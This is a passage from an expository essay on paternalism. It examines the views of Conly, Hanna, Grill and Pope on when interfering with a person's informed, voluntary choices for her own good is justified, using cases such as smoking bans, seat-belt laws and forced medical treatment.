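Conly defends this partly by attacking the distinctions other philosophers draw. Soft paternalists allow interference with uninformed choices, but a motorcyclist who can recite the accident statistics may only "sort of know" what living with a brain injury would be like. Others accept high taxes on cigarettes but not a ban, although a high enough tax stops poorer smokers just as a ban would. Mill noticed this too, and concluded that taxing drink just to make it harder to get was as objectionable as prohibiting it. Conly thinks these are differences of degree, and that the only sensible test is therefore whether interference does more good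 than harm.

In her best cases, as with the unsafe bridge, people are failing to reach their own goals. The man with the antifreeze doesn't want to drink poison, and a smoker who has tried to quit eight times may welcome a ban. But suppose a woman smokes because she enjoys it, has watched her mother die of lung cancer, and still thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. She isn't failing to reach her own goals. The distinction between informed and uninformed people may be blurred, but she is clearly informed.

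A smoking ban can't easily exempt smokers who don't want to stop. If 70 in 100 smokers want to stop, a ban helps those 70 and overrules the other 30, and Conly could argue that the benefits justify this. An adviser dealing with one smoker can't use that argument, because he can ask her whether she wants to stop.

### Counting a person's own good

Jason Hanna argues in *In Our Best Interest* (2018) that people may intervene in someone's affairs whenever this serves her best interest without wronging anyone else. They may do so even if, unlike the smoker, she isn't mistaken about her own goals. On this view, Bob's doctor may operate despite his refusal if the feeding tube would do him more good than forcing it on him would do him harm. His refusal still matters because forced surgery would be frightening and might destroy his trust in doctors.

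Hanna could still support a general rule against forced surgery because doctors make mistakes. But that wouldn't explain why Bob seems to have a complaint even against a doctor who made no mistake.

Grill's criticism is more modest than Hanna's view, because he thinks people should very often be free to make their own mistakes. He rejects only the idea that a person's own good is never a valid reason for interfering with her voluntary choices. In one of his examples, a woman is about to perform a spectacular stunt that could injure her and poses a small risk to a passer-by. She knows the risks. Suppose her liberty counts for 10, the passer-by's safety for 8 and her own health for 3. Her health and the passer-by's safety together outweigh her liberty by 11 to 10, but if others must ignore her health, her liberty outweighs the passer-by's safety by 10 to 8.

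Grill adds that the woman may agree with us about how much her health matters, and object only because she cares less than we do about the passer-by. It then seems strange to exclude a reason whose strength nobody disputes. But people can agree that a reason is strong without agreeing that others may act on it. The father who asks for the salt knows it is bad for him, and his daughter still isn't entitled to keep it from him. The woman could similarly say that the danger to the passer-by must be enough on its own to justify stopping her.

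Grill's other arguments concern the line between people who have the right to decide and people who don't. Liberty matters to a fourteen-year-old too, but her parents may weigh it against her health. Grill sees no reason why adults' liberty should be so different in kind that their health no longer counts at all. He also objects that a tiny difference in how voluntary a choice is can change interference from clearly justified to clearly unjustified. In C's case, for example, if MacDonald had read the finely balanced evidence slightly differently, the court could have considered whether doctors should sedate her and give her dialysis against her will.

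Defenders of the right can answer that authority often changes hands suddenly. When the sale of a house goes through at noon, the seller loses the right to paint the door, though nothing about the door has changed. In the same way, the value of liberty may grow gradually through the teenage years while the right to the final say begins at a particular point. This explains how a jump is possible. But lawmakers can set the moment of sale wherever it is convenient, and Grill thinks a basic moral principle can't depend on such a convention. He recommends that opponents of paternalism let a person's own good count for gradually less as her choice becomes more voluntary. That would remove the jump, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh a fully voluntary refusal unless her good eventually stopped counting altogether.

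### Seat belts

According to Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), Feinberg treated autonomy as a "moral trump card" in *Harm to Self*, but two years later he accepted that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for interfering, though rarely, if ever, strong enough to prevail.

Seat-belt laws are a good test of how much weight a person's own choice should have. Fastening a belt for three seconds on two journeys a day takes about 30 hours over fifty years, and the belt may save the wearer's life. Part of the case for the law is that it protects others, since a passenger without a belt can injure other people in the car. Some drivers may also be glad of a law that makes them do what they would otherwise forget. But neither reason applies to a woman who drives alone, has thought about it, and would rather not wear a belt. If the law is justified in her case,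 it is because her safety outweighs her choice.

Pope gives seven conditions for overruling someone like her. The interference must aim to prevent significant harm, be likely to work, do less harm than it prevents, and restrict the person no more than necessary. There must be no morally better alternative that restricts them less. The person's choice must be either unimportant to their autonomy or irrational. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.

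A seat-belt law probably meets all these conditions, because few people build their lives around driving without a belt. Withdrawing a woman's application for a job in London almost certainly doesn't, since the job matters to her plans and she can leave if she hates it. The case of Bob's feeding tube is less clear. What happens to his body is important to his autonomy, so Pope's conditions protect his refusal only if it isn't irrational. Many doctors would say it is, and Bob would then have to persuade them otherwise before his refusal counted.
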